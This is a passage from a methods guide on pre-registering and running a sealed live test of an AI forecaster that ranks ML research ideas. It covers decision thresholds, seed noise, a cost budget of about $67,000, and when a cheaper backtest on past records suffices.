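4. **Freeze the forecaster and time-stamp its answers.** One version, with its model, prompt and tools fixed, gives a probability for each pair in both orders, and the lab averages the two. It sends a hash of the complete file to the outsider before the first run starts.
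5. **Seal the results.** A coding agent that can't see the forecasts implements every idea with the same budget. Only two people who had no part in building the forecaster can open the results, and they wait until all the runs have finished.
6. **Keep a log of trials.** The log lists every version of the forecaster that the lab scored on older data, including the ones it abandoned. Only the frozen version enters this test.
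7. **Run one main analysis.** The lab subtracts the baseline's accuracy from the forecaster's and calculates a 95% interval by resampling whole problems. Brier scores, calibration and the other baselines are secondary, and a good result on one of them can't rescue a bad main result.
8. **Decide in advance what counts as failure.** The lab won't use the forecaster to reject ideas unless the whole interval for its lead is above zero. If the whole interval is below ten points, the lab concludes that the forecaster lacks the lead it was looking for.

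The three seeds make the labels more reliable. If the true gap between two ideas equals the standard deviation between seeds, one run of each would rank the better idea first 76% of the time, and three runs of each would raise that to 89%. Noise still lowers the highest possible score, but the lab keeps the close pairs because it will face many of them in real use.

With 600 pairs, the margin of error on the lead is about 7 points, so the main analysis can end in three ways:

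| Measured lead over the baseline | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 2 to 16 | Pass |
| 5 points | −2 to 12 | Unresolved, so the lab doesn't use it |
| 1 point | −6 to 8 | Fail |

If the result is unresolved, the lab should plan a larger test with new sealed results. Adding pairs to the current test until the forecaster passes would give it several chances to pass by luck.

A pass shows that the forecaster can choose between two random ideas at this scale, but the lab will use it to pick a few from a long list. So in a follow-up, the forecaster ranks 1,000 new ideas, and the lab runs the top 80 and a random 40 of the rest, as in the example above. The lab should keep doing the random runs for as long as it uses the forecaster, because the forecaster's accuracy may fall when research methods change.

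### Cost, and when a backtest is enough

The table gives a rough budget. It assumes $3 per hour for an H100 chip, $5 per idea for a coding agent and $100 per hour for staff. It also assumes $1 per forecast by a frontier model with search, which is about what FutureSearch pays.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs for the 600 pairs | 1,200 ideas × 3 seeds × 2 hours = 7,200 chip-hours | $21,600 |
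| Runs of the unchanged recipes | 120 recipes × 3 seeds × 2 hours = 720 chip-hours | $2,160 |
| Repairs and repeats | 800 chip-hours | $2,400 |
| Runs for the follow-up | 120 ideas × 3 seeds × 2 hours = 720 chip-hours | $2,160 |
| Forecasts | 1,200 for the pairs and 1,000 for the follow-up | $2,200 |
| Coding agents | 1,320 ideas | $6,600 |
| Staff | 300 hours, mostly checking code | $30,000 |
| Total | 9,440 chip-hours | About $67,000 |

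Running the unchanged recipes shows how many ideas improve on what the lab already does, which the pairs alone can't show. All the runs would take about six days on 64 chips. The main test takes about 11 weeks in total: two for the plan and a small pilot, four to collect proposals, one to freeze the forecasts, three to code and run the ideas, and one for the analysis. The follow-up takes perhaps another month.

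The length of the runs affects the budget most. If each run took 40 hours instead of two, the computing alone would cost about $570,000. A lab could keep the short runs and repeat 20 random pairs at ten times the compute, which would add 2,400 chip-hours. That would show whether the order of the ideas often reversed at the larger scale, but it wouldn't measure how often.

A backtest on 600 pairs from the lab's own records would need no new runs. The forecasts would cost about $1,200 and take a few hours, so a backtest is the right way to find bugs and drop weak prompts. It is often enough to reject a forecaster too. Leakage usually raises scores, so a forecaster that can't beat a simple baseline with leakage is unlikely to beat it without leakage.

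A backtest may be enough to approve a forecaster if mistakes do little harm. If the lab will eventually run every idea and uses the forecaster only to decide the order, a bad ranking wastes some time but doesn't eliminate any ideas. The backtest should still use recent, unpublished experiments with sealed results. Records of past experiments contain only ideas that somebody chose to run, so the score applies only to ideas that would have passed the same selection.

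Each new generation of models needs a newer backtest. Wang, Wang and Deng built a question generator that accepts any date their news archive covers, so testers can make a new question set whenever they need one. A lab can also make new question sets from its latest experiments.

The live test is worth its cost when the forecaster will be used to rule out ideas without ever trying them, or when the lab wants to make a public claim about the forecaster's skill. Its $67,000 cost would be excessive for a forecaster that directs $100,000 of computing a year, but small for one that directs $100 million.
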